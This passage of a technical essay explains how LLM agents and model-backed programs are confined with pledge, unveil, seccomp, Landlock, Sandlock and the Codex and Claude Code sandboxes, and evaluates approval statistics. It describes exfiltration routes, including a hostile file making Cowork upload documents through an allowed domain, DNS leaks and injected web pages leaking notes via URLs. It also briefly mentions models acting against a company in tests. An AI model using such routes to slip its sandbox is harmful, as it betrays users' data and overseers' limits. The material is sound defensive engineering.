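The same update corrected how the kernel checked paths, which shows that kernel enforcement also depends on correct code. pledge had always made exceptions for a few system files, such as time-zone data, and any code in a process could use these exceptions. The update stopped code from using `..` to leave the time-zone folder, a trick that Janus had guarded against in 1996. In May, version 7.9 added a separate, read-only system call that only the C library can use to open those files (OpenBSD, 2026).

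While working on `openrsync`, a tool for synchronising files, de Raadt wanted to limit which parts of the file system it could access, but couldn't do so with pledge and unveil. Antipov reported in October 2026 that de Raadt had proposed new options for opening files that would block absolute paths and any attempt to leave a folder with `..`. The developers were still discussing the proposal then and had not added it to OpenBSD.

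In November OpenBSD made these restrictions easier to inspect. Hansteen (2026), in *OpenBSD top(1) adds flag to show chroot, pledge and unveil status*, reports that `top`, the command that lists running processes, can now display each process's pledge promises and indicate whether it uses unveil. An administrator could use it to confirm that Ana's sorter had given up the ability to start programs. But `top` shows only a status letter for unveil, so the administrator would still have to read the sorter's code to find out which folders it could access.

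## Self-confinement on Linux: seccomp and Landlock

On Linux, developers have to combine seccomp and Landlock to get the effect of pledge and unveil. seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. Landlock limits which files it can use and, on newer kernels, which network ports. They take more work to use than OpenBSD's calls, but any program the process starts inherits both sets of limits. Without this inheritance, a coding agent's shell commands would run without these limits.

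### Filtering system calls

seccomp's original strict mode leaves a process only four system calls. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the process can read from and write to files that are already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. If it tries anything else, the kernel kills it. That suits a program that only computes, but Ana's sorter would die when it opened its first letter.

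In filter mode, the developer chooses which system calls the process may make. The process gives the kernel a short program, the filter, which the kernel runs before every system call. The filter receives the call's number and up to six arguments, and returns an action, which can allow the call, log and allow it, refuse it with an error, or kill the process. As with pledge, the developer can therefore either stop the sorter or give the model an error to react to.

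A process can add more filters later but can't remove one. If several filters return different actions, the kernel takes the most restrictive one. Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in force when a process loads a different program.

pledge groups operations by purpose, while a seccomp filter deals in raw call numbers, so the developer has to know exactly which calls the program's libraries make. glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, used to open files with a call named `open`, but version 2.26 switched to `openat`. A filter that allowed only the older call would have broken the program after a routine update.

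Some processors also accept more than one numbering of system calls. An attacker may be able to bypass a filter that doesn't check which numbering is in use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes skipping this check as the biggest pitfall.

The manual strongly recommends listing the allowed calls instead of the forbidden ones. A developer can compile the list by running the program with a filter that only logs calls, but the log will omit calls from any code that didn't run during the test. If the sorter handles a dropped connection with a call that never came up in testing, the kernel might kill the sorter months later.

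### No new privileges

Before an ordinary user's process can install a filter, it has to set the `no_new_privs` flag, available since Linux 3.5. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that starting a program can grant it privileges its parent didn't have. The usual case is a program that runs with the rights of its file's owner.

Without the flag, an attacker could use a filter to subvert such a program. The manual describes a filter that makes `setuid`, the call that changes a process's user ID, report success without doing anything. The attacker then runs a program that starts with administrator rights and calls `setuid` to give them up. Because the call appears to work, the program continues with those rights, and the attacker may be able to influence it.

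Once a process has set the flag, neither it nor its children can gain privileges by starting another program, and they can't clear the flag. This doesn't hinder the sorter, but it stops a coding agent from using `sudo`, the usual command for acting as administrator. The agent therefore can't install system-wide software, a restriction many users would welcome.

### Why a filter can't protect a particular file

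When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address where the file's path is stored. A seccomp filter can inspect that address, a number such as `0x7ffd5c3a1e40`, but can't read the path stored there. It therefore can't tell whether the program is opening a water bill or Ana's private keys.

According to *Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2023), this restriction is meant to prevent race conditions. If a filter could read the path, another thread of the same program could change the path after the filter approved it and before the kernel used it.

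A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether or, because the mode is a plain number, allow opening them only for reading. But it can't allow `Inbox` while refusing the keys. It also can't restrict which servers a program connects to, since the server's address is in memory too. The kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and suggests combining it with other mechanisms.

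### Passing the decision to a supervisor

Since Linux 5.0 (March 2019), a filter has been able to pass a system call to another process for a decision. *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the manual page for this feature, demonstrates it with a process that tries to create folders:

1. The process installs a filter that returns "notify" for `mkdir`, the call that creates a folder, and gives a supervising process access to the notifications.
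2. When it calls `mkdir`, the kernel pauses it and sends the supervisor the call's number and arguments.
3. The supervisor reads the path from the paused process's memory, which a filter can't do.
4. If the path is under `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the folder itself. If the path begins with `./`, it tells the kernel to carry out the original call. It refuses nearly everything else with an error.
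5. The kernel passes the result back, and the process continues.

Telling the kernel to carry out the original call reintroduces the race, because the kernel reads the path again and an attacker may have changed it since the supervisor checked it. The manual therefore rules out using the mechanism to implement a security policy.

The reason for that warning doesn't apply if the supervisor copies the path, checks the copy and acts on that copy itself, because later changes to the original have no effect. Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor has also been able to open a file and pass the open file descriptor to the paused process.

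A supervisor can apply rules that a fixed filter can't express, such as limits on particular servers. But it is a second program that must keep running and contain no serious mistakes.

### Landlock's three calls

Landlock restricts access to particular folders without a supervisor, and an ordinary process needs no administrator's help to use it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation, describes three steps, each with its own system call:

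1. `landlock_create_ruleset` creates a ruleset and lists the rights it will handle, such as reading files, deleting files or connecting to a TCP port. (TCP is the protocol that carries most web traffic.)
2. `landlock_add_rule` makes an exception. It names a folder and the handled rights that the process keeps inside it, or a port and what the process may do with it.
3. `landlock_restrict_self` puts the ruleset into force. From then on the process can add restrictions but never remove any.

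unveil hides the whole file system at its first call, but Landlock restricts nothing until the third step. After that, the kernel refuses every handled right for which there is no exception. With one exception, moving files between folders, a right that the developer left out of the ruleset remains unrestricted. This departs from fail-safe defaults. Salaün's reason is compatibility: if a new kernel automatically restricted everything it knew about, an update could break programs that had worked before.

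Landlock checks access when a process opens a file, so files opened before the process confined itself stay usable. The sorter can read its settings before confining itself, as it can on OpenBSD.

As of October 2026, Landlock can't restrict `stat`, which reports whether a file exists, its size and its date, or `chmod`, which changes who may use it. An attacker who took over a sorter that used only Landlock couldn't read Ana's private keys but could make them readable to every other user of the machine. A seccomp filter can prevent this by forbidding `chmod` altogether, since it needs only the call's number to do so.

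When Landlock refuses a request, it returns an error and the process continues. Since Linux 6.15, the kernel can log refusals and where they came from (Openwall, 2025). By default it logs them for a program that confines itself, because the program's own rules should allow all the access it needs, so a refusal usually points to a bug or an attack. If Ana saw in the log that the sorter had tried to open her keys, she would have reason to look closely at that day's post.

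### Inheritance and layers

A process's Landlock limits apply to every child it creates and stay in force when the child loads another program. On Linux, `pdftotext` therefore starts with all of the sorter's path limits, whereas on OpenBSD it would normally start without them.

The same holds for commands that a model writes. Suppose a coding agent's harness creates a child process that confines itself to the project folder and the system's program files before it loads a shell. The model then proposes `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, the command that destroyed a Reddit user's home folder. The shell could still delete anything in the project, including the three listed folders, but nothing else in the home folder.

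A child process can add its own ruleset, which the kernel stacks on top of the inherited one. Access then requires permission from every layer. If the sorter may read all of `Inbox` and its converter confines itself to one PDF, the converter can read only that PDF. Even if the converter's ruleset allowed the whole disk, the converter could access only what the sorter can.

The kernel allows at most 16 layers, and a process that tries to add another gets an error. That is plenty for the sorter, but an agent whose shell starts build tools that start other programs could reach the limit if many of them confine themselves.

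Landlock also stops a confined process from inspecting or controlling processes outside its limits. Otherwise an attacker could take over another of Ana's programs and use that program's access.

A process's threads share the same memory, but by default `landlock_restrict_self` restricts only the thread that calls it. If a library has already started a background thread, that thread keeps its full access. To prevent this, a developer can confine the process before any other thread starts or, since Linux 7.0, set an option that applies the limits to all threads at once.

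### What successive kernels added

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 and has gained features in stages. Each stage has an ABI (application binary interface) version number, which a program can get from the kernel. The features below come from the October 2026 documentation, and the kernel versions up to 7.1 come from Arch Linux's *Landlock(7)*.

| ABI version | Kernel | What a program could newly do |
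|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Restrict reading, writing, creating, deleting and running files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Allow moving files between folders, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Restrict truncation, which cuts a file short or empties it |
| 4 | 6.7 | Restrict TCP connections by port |
| 5 | 6.10 | Restrict special commands to hardware devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Block signals to outside processes, and one kind of local connection to them |
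| 7 | 6.15 | Control the logging of refusals |
| 8 | 7.0 | Confine all threads at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Restrict local connections made through a socket file |
| 10 | 7.2 | Restrict UDP, the protocol that most name lookups use |
| 11 | 7.3 | Set `no_new_privs` only if confinement succeeds |
| 12 | Probably after 7.3 | Restrict individual administrator powers and the creation of container-like environments |

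Landlock versions 10 and 11 belong to Linux 7.2 and 7.3, according to Salaün's merge requests, *Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) and *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026). Salaün's *Landlock* patch series (2026) shows that the features of version 12 were still under review in late July, and the changes for 7.3 don't include them.

Until version 9, a confined process could connect to any local service that Ana could reach through a socket file. Some of these services hold unlocked login keys or can start containers, so a process that couldn't read a key might still have been able to use it.

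### The document sorter on Linux

A Linux version of the sorter could start like this. All-caps names without a `PR_` prefix stand for lists of Landlock constants, and `allow_folder` and `allow_tcp_port` are short functions that call `landlock_add_rule`.

```c
load_settings();
load_provider_key();
load_certificates();
look_up_provider_address();

struct landlock_ruleset_attr handled = {
    .handled_access_fs  = ALL_FILE_RIGHTS,
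    .handled_access_net = ALL_TCP_AND_UDP_RIGHTS,
    .scoped             = ALL_SCOPES
};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&handled, sizeof(handled), 0);

allow_folder(rules, "/home/ana/Inbox",  READ);
allow_folder(rules, "/home/ana/Sorted", WRITE_AND_CREATE);
allow_tcp_port(rules, 443);

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rules, 0);
install_seccomp_filter();

sort_letters();
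```

The program installs the seccomp filter last so that the filter's list of allowed calls can leave out the ones that set up Landlock. The list also leaves out `chmod` and the calls that start programs, and the kernel kills the process if it attempts any of these. As before, the example omits the error checks that a real program needs.

The sorter looks up the provider's address before it confines itself. If it did this later, it would need permission to send lookups to port 53 over both UDP and TCP. Name lookups can leak data, as the attack on Claude Code through `ping` showed, so it is safer to block them. However, Ana has to restart the sorter if the provider's address changes.

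The two versions of the sorter behave differently in several cases:

| Attempted action | OpenBSD | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's private keys | Fails, as if the file didn't exist | Fails with "permission denied" |
| Find out whether some other file exists, and its size | Fails | Succeeds if the filter allows `stat` |
| Make the private keys readable to other users | Fails | The filter kills the sorter; Landlock alone would allow it |
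| Delete a document in `Sorted` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Overwrite a document in `Sorted` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Start another program | The kernel kills the sorter | The kernel kills the sorter |
| Send letters to some other server | Succeeds | Succeeds if the server accepts connections on port 443 |

Landlock protects files from deletion better than unveil does, because it has separate rights for creating and removing files, while unveil's `c` permission covers both. Landlock can't prevent the sorter from overwriting files in `Sorted`, because the sorter needs write access there to fill the files it creates.

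The different error messages may also affect the model's behavior, since it gets an explicit refusal only on Linux. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 acted against a company much less often after seeing a notice that access was not permitted. This suggests that a clear refusal is better for some models, though a more persistent model may respond to it by trying another way.

The OpenBSD version is much shorter and easier to check. A reviewer can read its promises and paths in a minute, but the Linux version also depends on long lists of access rights and system call numbers.

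### Port 443 is not a server

The sorter's network rule, like the example in Salaün's March 2026 documentation, allows TCP connections only to port 443, the port HTTPS normally uses. This keeps the sorter from connecting to the ports normally used for email or remote login. But Landlock's network rules can't name a host, so the sorter can connect to any server that accepts connections on port 443.

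This would hardly stop an attacker who had taken over the harness from stealing Ana's letters. The attacker could set up a web server, which would use port 443 anyway, and send the letters there. seccomp doesn't help, because its filter can't read the server's address.

As on OpenBSD, the sorter can connect to the provider before it confines itself and then give up the right to make new connections. The existing connection keeps working because Landlock's TCP rights cover connecting and listening, not sending data over an open connection. The seccomp filter can also block the system calls that create connections, whatever the protocol.

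A program that needs to reconnect without restarting could use a proxy, a separate process that forwards traffic only to approved servers. Connecting to the proxy through a socket file works better than using a TCP port, because Landlock can identify the file by its path and the developer can then forbid TCP and UDP entirely. If the program were allowed to connect to the proxy's port number instead, it could also reach an attacker's server listening on the same port.

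Wang and Zheng point out that even if a rule names the server, a program allowed to contact a model provider may also be able to reach an attacker's endpoint at the same address. The attack on Claude Cowork worked this way.

### When the kernel is too old

Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which the program checks the Landlock ABI version, drops any restriction the kernel doesn't support, and applies the rest. If Landlock is missing, his sample code prints a message and continues. The example in Arch Linux's manual page does the same, with the comment "Graceful fallback: Do nothing."

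With best-effort code, the Landlock part of the sorter would give Ana very different protection on different kernels:

- On Linux 5.10 it would do nothing, because that kernel predates Landlock.
- On Linux 6.1 the sorter couldn't read her keys, but Landlock couldn't stop an attacker from emptying any file she can change, because that kernel can't restrict truncation.
- On Linux 6.6 the limits on reading, changing and deleting ordinary files would apply, but the sorter could contact any server on any port.

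It would sort letters equally well on all three, so Ana probably wouldn't notice. Landlock can also be absent from a recent kernel if the system's builders left it out or an administrator didn't enable it at start-up.

For a conventional program, best-effort confinement is reasonable. An image converter is useful without confinement, attacks on it are rare, and some protection is better than none. An LLM-backed program depends much more on its limits because it can take surprising actions in normal operation. If its developer promises on the website that it can read only two folders, running it without that limit breaks the promise. The developer should decide which restrictions are essential and have the program exit at startup if any of them can't be applied.

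The check takes a few lines:

```c
int abi = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
                                  LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (abi < 10) {
    fprintf(stderr, "This kernel can't confine the sorter.\n");
    exit(1);
}
```

The sorter needs version 10 because the example restricts UDP. If Landlock is missing or disabled, the call returns a negative number, so the same test covers that case. The error code shows which of the two it is, and the sorter could use this to tell Ana what to change. Checking the kernel's version number would be less reliable because, according to Arch Linux's manual page, suppliers may add newer features to older kernels.

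The program must also exit if any later step fails. A kernel rejects a ruleset that contains rights it doesn't support, so a program that requests everything it needs and exits on any error is already strict. Best-effort code removes the unsupported rights first, so it never triggers that error.

As a last check, the sorter could try to open a file that should now be off limits, such as Ana's command-line start-up script, and exit if it succeeds. This would also catch a mistake in the rules, which a version check can't do.

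Requiring Landlock version 10 excludes every standard kernel before 7.2, so many people couldn't run the sorter. The developer can support older systems by having the sorter connect first and then using the seccomp filter to block new connections. Landlock then has to restrict only access to ordinary files. Version 3 (Linux 6.2) is enough for that if the sorter confines itself before it starts any other threads.

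### Sandlock

Sandlock, an agent sandbox that Wang and Zheng described in May 2026, combines all three mechanisms. It is designed to enforce each limit at the earliest point where it can reliably tell whether an action is allowed.

| Mechanism | What Sandlock uses it for |
|---|---|
| Landlock | Readable and writable folders, TCP ports, signals and some local connections |
| seccomp filter | System calls that the program may never make and that Landlock doesn't cover |
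| Supervisor | Limits on particular servers and web addresses, the arguments of new commands, memory use, the number of processes, and file changes that the user can later keep or discard |

The kernel can enforce the first two by itself, so they add little overhead. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on information available only while the program runs. To enforce a host limit, Sandlock looks up each permitted server name once, at the start, and keeps the resulting addresses. When the confined program tries to connect, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. It never lets the original call continue, which avoids the race described in the manual.

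Commands are harder, because the supervisor can't start one on the program's behalf. If a developer wants to inspect a command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them in memory, and refuses the command if it can't freeze them all. Wang and Zheng still don't treat this inspection as a barrier, because an attacker can rename a forbidden tool or write another version of it.

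Sandlock requires Landlock's ABI version 6 and won't run without it, rather than applying Landlock on a best-effort basis. The paper says Landlock can't control UDP, which was true in May but changed with Linux 7.2.

Sandlock's security depends on the kernel, its own supervisor and the software that runs the agent. Its threat model excludes deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources and attackers who already have administrator rights. The supervisor enforces its memory limit by counting what a program requests through certain system calls, which is good enough for accidents but not for a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

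The Sandlock tests used a modest workstation running Linux 6.18, with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. Start-up times are medians of 20 runs of a trivial command. The throughput test ran the Redis database five times with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients.

| Measurement | Unconfined | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
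| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of unconfined throughput |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of unconfined throughput |
| Network round trip when the supervisor handles each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

Five milliseconds is short enough to give each command an agent runs its own sandbox. The Redis result is less informative about agents, because that test used only Sandlock's default static rules and the supervisor had little to do. In the network test, the supervisor added about 35 microseconds per message. No user would notice this delay, because a call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

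Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the limits, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a server that isn't on the list, and Sandlock passed all of them. These were single, predictable attempts, not an effort to break out. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng have left a systematic study of compatibility for later.

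A harness can use Sandlock to wrap each command it starts, which applies all three mechanisms, or it can call `confine()` to restrict itself. `confine()` applies only the Landlock rules, because the supervisor has to be a separate parent process. If the sorter's developer chose `confine()`, the sorter would have folder limits and a port limit but could still contact any server on port 443.

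## Choosing limits for a program whose needs are not known in advance

Ana's sorter does one job, so its developer could list the two folders and one server it needs before she received any letters, but a coding agent's developer can't make such a list. A user might first ask the agent to rename some variables, which requires only the project folder, and later ask it to update a library, which requires a package server that nobody anticipated when the session began.

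Self-confinement is irreversible, so a process that gives up network access at start-up can't do a later task that needs it. But a process that keeps every permission some future task might need keeps nearly all of the user's permissions. Developers of general agents have mostly set tight limits on the commands an agent runs and left a process outside those limits that can grant exemptions, so the protection depends on who controls that process.

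### A program with few needs: llamafile

llamafile packages a language model and the code that runs it in a single file, which people can start on their own computers. As a server, it accepts requests, has the model generate text and returns the result. Its developers use versions of pledge and unveil that also work on Linux, where they rely on seccomp and Landlock.

According to the llamafile documentation's *Security* page, pledge is on by default and unveil is optional. On Linux, once the llamafile server has started, it can read files and answer incoming connections, but it can't open a connection itself, change a file or start a program. Somebody who took it over with a malformed model file couldn't make it upload the user's documents to another server, although an attacker who was already connected could still receive them in a reply. The restriction is weaker on OpenBSD, where pledge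 has no promise for accepting connections without making them, so the server keeps `inet`, which allows both.

By default, the server can read every file that its user can. The developers chose this because a request may refer to an image or another file, and the server receives the path only after unveil would have to lock its list. The option `--confine-reads` locks the list anyway. The server can then read only the folders that hold the program, the model and any media the user specified at start-up, and requests for other files fail. The limit applies to whole folders, so a private file in the model's folder stays readable.

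On macOS, Windows and older Linux kernels, both calls do nothing, and llamafile keeps running after logging that it has no sandbox. It also skips the sandbox whenever it uses a graphics processor, because the drivers need access to devices that no promise covers. The documentation calls this "the common production case". Starting llamafile in the simplest way, with the chat interface and the server in one process, skips the sandbox too. Many users therefore run llamafile without a sandbox, even though sandboxing is on by default.

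That is less risky than running the sorter unconfined. Unless the user switches on tools, the model's output is only text for whoever sent the request, so a strange answer doesn't open any file. Switching on server-side tools also restores the server's right to make outgoing connections. llamafile needs its limits mainly to guard against attackers. Even so, its developers couldn't list one need in advance, the file paths in requests, and they left that permission broad.

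### Two coding agents

In OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the harness runs commands that the model writes and confines them. On Linux, both products start these commands through bubblewrap, which restricts a process's view of the file system and the network. The same limits apply to everything a command starts. The harness itself keeps the user's full permissions because it has to contact the model provider and because the next command may need different limits.

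The defaults below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's guide to its sandbox. For Claude Code, the rows on writing, reading and the network apply only if someone has turned on the sandbox.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in a new session | On | Off |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
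| What commands can read | Most files, unless the user restricts this | Most files, unless the user restricts this |
| Network for commands | Off | No hosts at first; each new host needs approval |
| Who approves an exemption | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user chooses one | A second model in auto mode, the user in manual mode |
| If the limits can't be enforced | Refuses to run the command | Runs the command without them |

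Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run, according to Anthropic's description of its permission modes. By default, a new user therefore has this review but no limit that the kernel enforces. In a comparison of ways to isolate the agent, Anthropic calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

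Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading the folder with her login keys, `cat` fails on those files, but Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files follows separate rules, so she has to block access there too. The sandbox's list of permitted hosts doesn't apply to the built-in web tool either. MCP servers, separate programs that give an agent extra tools, run with the user's full permissions.

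Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations as well as commands, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that MCP servers, connections to other apps and web browser use have their own controls. A user can put an MCP server under the sandbox's limits with the `codex sandbox` command, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) works through an example.

Both products let the user exempt commands permanently, and an exemption can allow more than it appears to. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user sees a prompt before the retry, unless an existing rule already approves the command. A user who allowed all `curl` commands to avoid interruptions has therefore also allowed these retries of `curl` outside the sandbox. Strict sandbox mode turns the retries off.

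Codex users can switch to full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals, unless an administrator prevents it. OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex internally includes sample settings that permit only the read-only and workspace modes.

When the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code continues without it unless the user or an administrator has set `failIfUnavailable`. Many Landlock programs make the same best-effort choice, but it is a poor default for software whose model writes its own commands.

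### Cowork without an exemption

Many people who use Claude Cowork can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic concluded that they shouldn't have to judge exceptions and that the boundary should be "absolute and always-on". The first version ran everything, including the harness, inside a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The only user files visible there were those in the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. Login credentials stayed outside, in the computer's password store.

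In Claude Code, a hostile prompt or a tired user's click can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox. In the original Cowork, no component had the authority to do that. A user could add a folder or connect another service, but nobody could exempt an individual command from the sandbox.

Anthropic gave up this design because it was unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. The company moved the harness onto the user's computer but kept running code inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, since they were hard to audit inside, broke when the virtual machine updated, and sometimes needed a database or another program on the user's computer.

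Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can use. That is reasonable for the commands the agent runs, but the harness reads the model's output and now runs outside the virtual machine, so a bug in it could expose more of the user's computer than before. An MCP server outside the virtual machine carries the same risk.

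Start-up failures prompted the change, and Anthropic doesn't mention any tasks that needed an exemption, so the episode isn't evidence that an absolute limit is impractical for office work. Another drawback of the virtual machine was that companies' security software couldn't inspect activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

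### What the approval figures measure

People who argue for sandboxing agents often cite two of Anthropic's figures. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and adding a sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. By August 2026, the approval rate Anthropic reported had reached 97%.

The rate at which users approve requests is a poor measure of harm. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous and users refuse seven. The approval rate is 93% whether or not the dangerous request is among those refused.

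Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence that people stop paying attention. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts might therefore keep users more alert, but the experiment didn't test this, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk.

The 84% figure measures interruptions. When the sandbox makes a request unnecessary, the command runs without anybody reviewing it. The operating system blocks the command from deleting a file outside the project, but not from deleting unsaved work inside it, which a user reading the request might have stopped. Both cases count equally toward the 84%. To find out how much harm the sandbox prevented, Anthropic would have to compare the damage in similar sessions with and without it.

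An illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI shows how well a default policy fits the work (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 needed an exemption, and a reviewer agent approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

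The default policy was therefore too narrow for about one action in fourteen, and the reviewer agent approved nearly all of those actions. Many were ordinary network calls or simple Python scripts. The number of mistakes among the 713 approvals is unknown.

Poorly fitting limits are themselves a security problem, because users respond by removing them. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with approvals drives people to full access, where the environment enforces no rules. In Anthropic's data from 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. Sandboxes have a similar problem. Anthropic describes them as high maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A somewhat looser policy that people leave on may protect them better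 than a strict one that they turn off.

### Limits for each task and each tool call

The needs of one task are easier to list than those of a whole session, and the needs of one tool call are easier still. When the model proposes fetching a particular web page, the URL identifies the host the call requires. The harness can then start a new process that gives up access to everything else, fetches the page and exits. The process never needs that access back, because the next call gets its own process.

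Codex's permission profiles let a user choose limits to suit the task. For example, the user can choose a read-only profile when asking for an explanation of some code and one with write access when asking for a change. Codex's cloud service changes the limits during a task. During set-up, it has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. Before the agent starts, it removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the internet. The sorter similarly loads its key and certificates before confining itself.

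Claude Code can set limits for a single command. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the model drafts part of its own policy by listing the hosts that a command needs beyond those already permitted. The classifier reviews this list together with the command. If the classifier approves the list, Claude Code allows access to those hosts only while that command runs.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to look up museum opening hours on the web and add them to her notes. It needs a tool that reads web pages and a tool that writes to her `Notes` folder. Nobody knows yet which museums she will ask about, so the web reader has to be able to contact any public site. In the format of Codex's permission profiles, the two policies could look like this:

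```toml
[permissions.web-reader.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.web-reader.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.web-reader.network.domains]
"*" = "allow"

[permissions.note-writer.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/Notes" = "write"

[permissions.note-writer.network]
enabled = false
```

`:minimal` stands for the system files that common tools need to run, and `*` stands for any public host. In this format, `write` also permits reading, which the note writer needs to add a line to an existing file. The developer could use the `codex sandbox` command to start each tool as a separate process under its own profile.

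If both tools ran in one process, that process would need a policy broad enough for either of them:

| | Web reader | Note writer | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact any public website | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read Ana's notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change Ana's notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send her notes to a stranger's server | No | No | Yes |

A shared policy must include all of the first three permissions, or one of the tools will break. Together, these permissions allow the notes to be sent over the network, which neither tool could do alone. Web pages are complicated, and the code that parses them is a likely place for a bug. An attacker who exploited one under the shared policy could copy every note to a server of their choice. Under the separate policies, the same attacker would control a process that can't open the notes. The difference grows with the number of tools, since a shared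 policy for ten tools gives each of them everything the other nine need.

Running the note writer and the web reader as separate processes doesn't stop notes from leaking through the model. If the note writer returned the text of old notes, that text would join the model's list of messages. Instructions in a hostile web page could then lead the model to request an address such as `evil.example/?q=` followed by the notes, and the web reader would fetch it without breaking its policy. The note writer should report only whether it succeeded, so that the model never receives the old notes. The model could still reveal what Ana wrote in her request.

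This works because adding opening hours doesn't require the model to read the notes. If Ana asked it to compare her notes with a museum's website, the model would need access to both, and the developer would have to restrict the permitted sites or check the outgoing addresses for private text.

A command that may write only in the project folder can still cause problems later if it leaves a script there that the user or a less confined tool runs. OpenAI warns about this risk with build steps and start-up files. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's own settings and to certain start-up files, even if a rule would otherwise allow them.

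For the same reason, each tool's policy has to cover both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that a hijacked agent could send out login keys if it had no network limits. Without file limits, it could escape from the sandbox and gain network access. The web reader's profile therefore includes a file rule, even though the tool never handles Ana's files.

### A leak through an approved domain

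A correctly enforced policy can still permit harm. A malicious file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account, even though every part of the sandbox applied its rules. The upload used Anthropic's file storage service, the Files API, and Cowork's network proxy let it through because `api.anthropic.com` was on its list of allowed domains.

The developers meant to let Cowork use the service only on this user's behalf, but their rule allowed any contact with the server, including uploading files to anybody's account. Anthropic had treated its list of domains as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating such a list as a grant of capabilities, because permitting a domain permits every function that the domain offers.

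Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which reads the traffic to `api.anthropic.com`. It forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch content from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side, because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

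Anthropic could write such a precise rule because it runs the service and issues the tokens, but most of the destinations an agent needs are run by others. One of OpenAI's sample profiles allows every subdomain of `github.com`, a site where anybody can open an account. Anthropic's guide warns that permitting GitHub can let data leak, and OpenAI's says that domain rules don't establish whether a permitted destination is trustworthy. Many coding tasks require GitHub. A developer who wants to allow only the user's own repositories needs a proxy that can read the encrypted requests, because a list of hosts can't distinguish one repository from another.

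Ana's sorter has the same weakness, even if it can contact only the model provider. Its developer could fix this with a small proxy that holds Ana's key, adds it to each request and forwards only requests to generate text. The sorter would connect only to the proxy. Her letters would still reach the provider, but under her own account, where an attacker couldn't collect them.

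## Restrictions that the model states, writes or can lift

A person wrote the two permission profiles for Ana's museum notes. Sometimes the model supplies the limit instead, and people say the model confines itself. This can mean three things, which differ in how far the limit still holds if a hostile letter or the model's own bad judgement later changes what it tries to do.

| | Example | If the model changes course |
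|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | The model writes "I will read only files in `Inbox`" | Nothing stops it, and the harness carries out its next tool call as usual |
| Written policy | The model writes a rule that permits reading only in `Inbox`, and the harness or the kernel enforces it | The rule still applies, unless the model can edit it |
| Liftable limit | The kernel blocks everything outside `Inbox`, but the model may request an exemption | The limit holds until whoever decides on exemptions grants one |

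Only a written policy that the model can't edit resembles a call to pledge or Landlock.

### Limits that the model states

A stated limit becomes part of the message list, so it probably has some influence on what the model does next. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such text a "Pretty Please" prompt. It accepts using these prompts to guide a model, but recommends ordinary code for any rule that code can check, such as which folders the model may use. Stated limits also lose influence over time, as Anthropic's replays showed, so a promise made before the first letter may have little effect by the sixtieth.

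Three of Anthropic's figures bear on how far a model can be trusted without a hard limit, though none of them counts promises kept.

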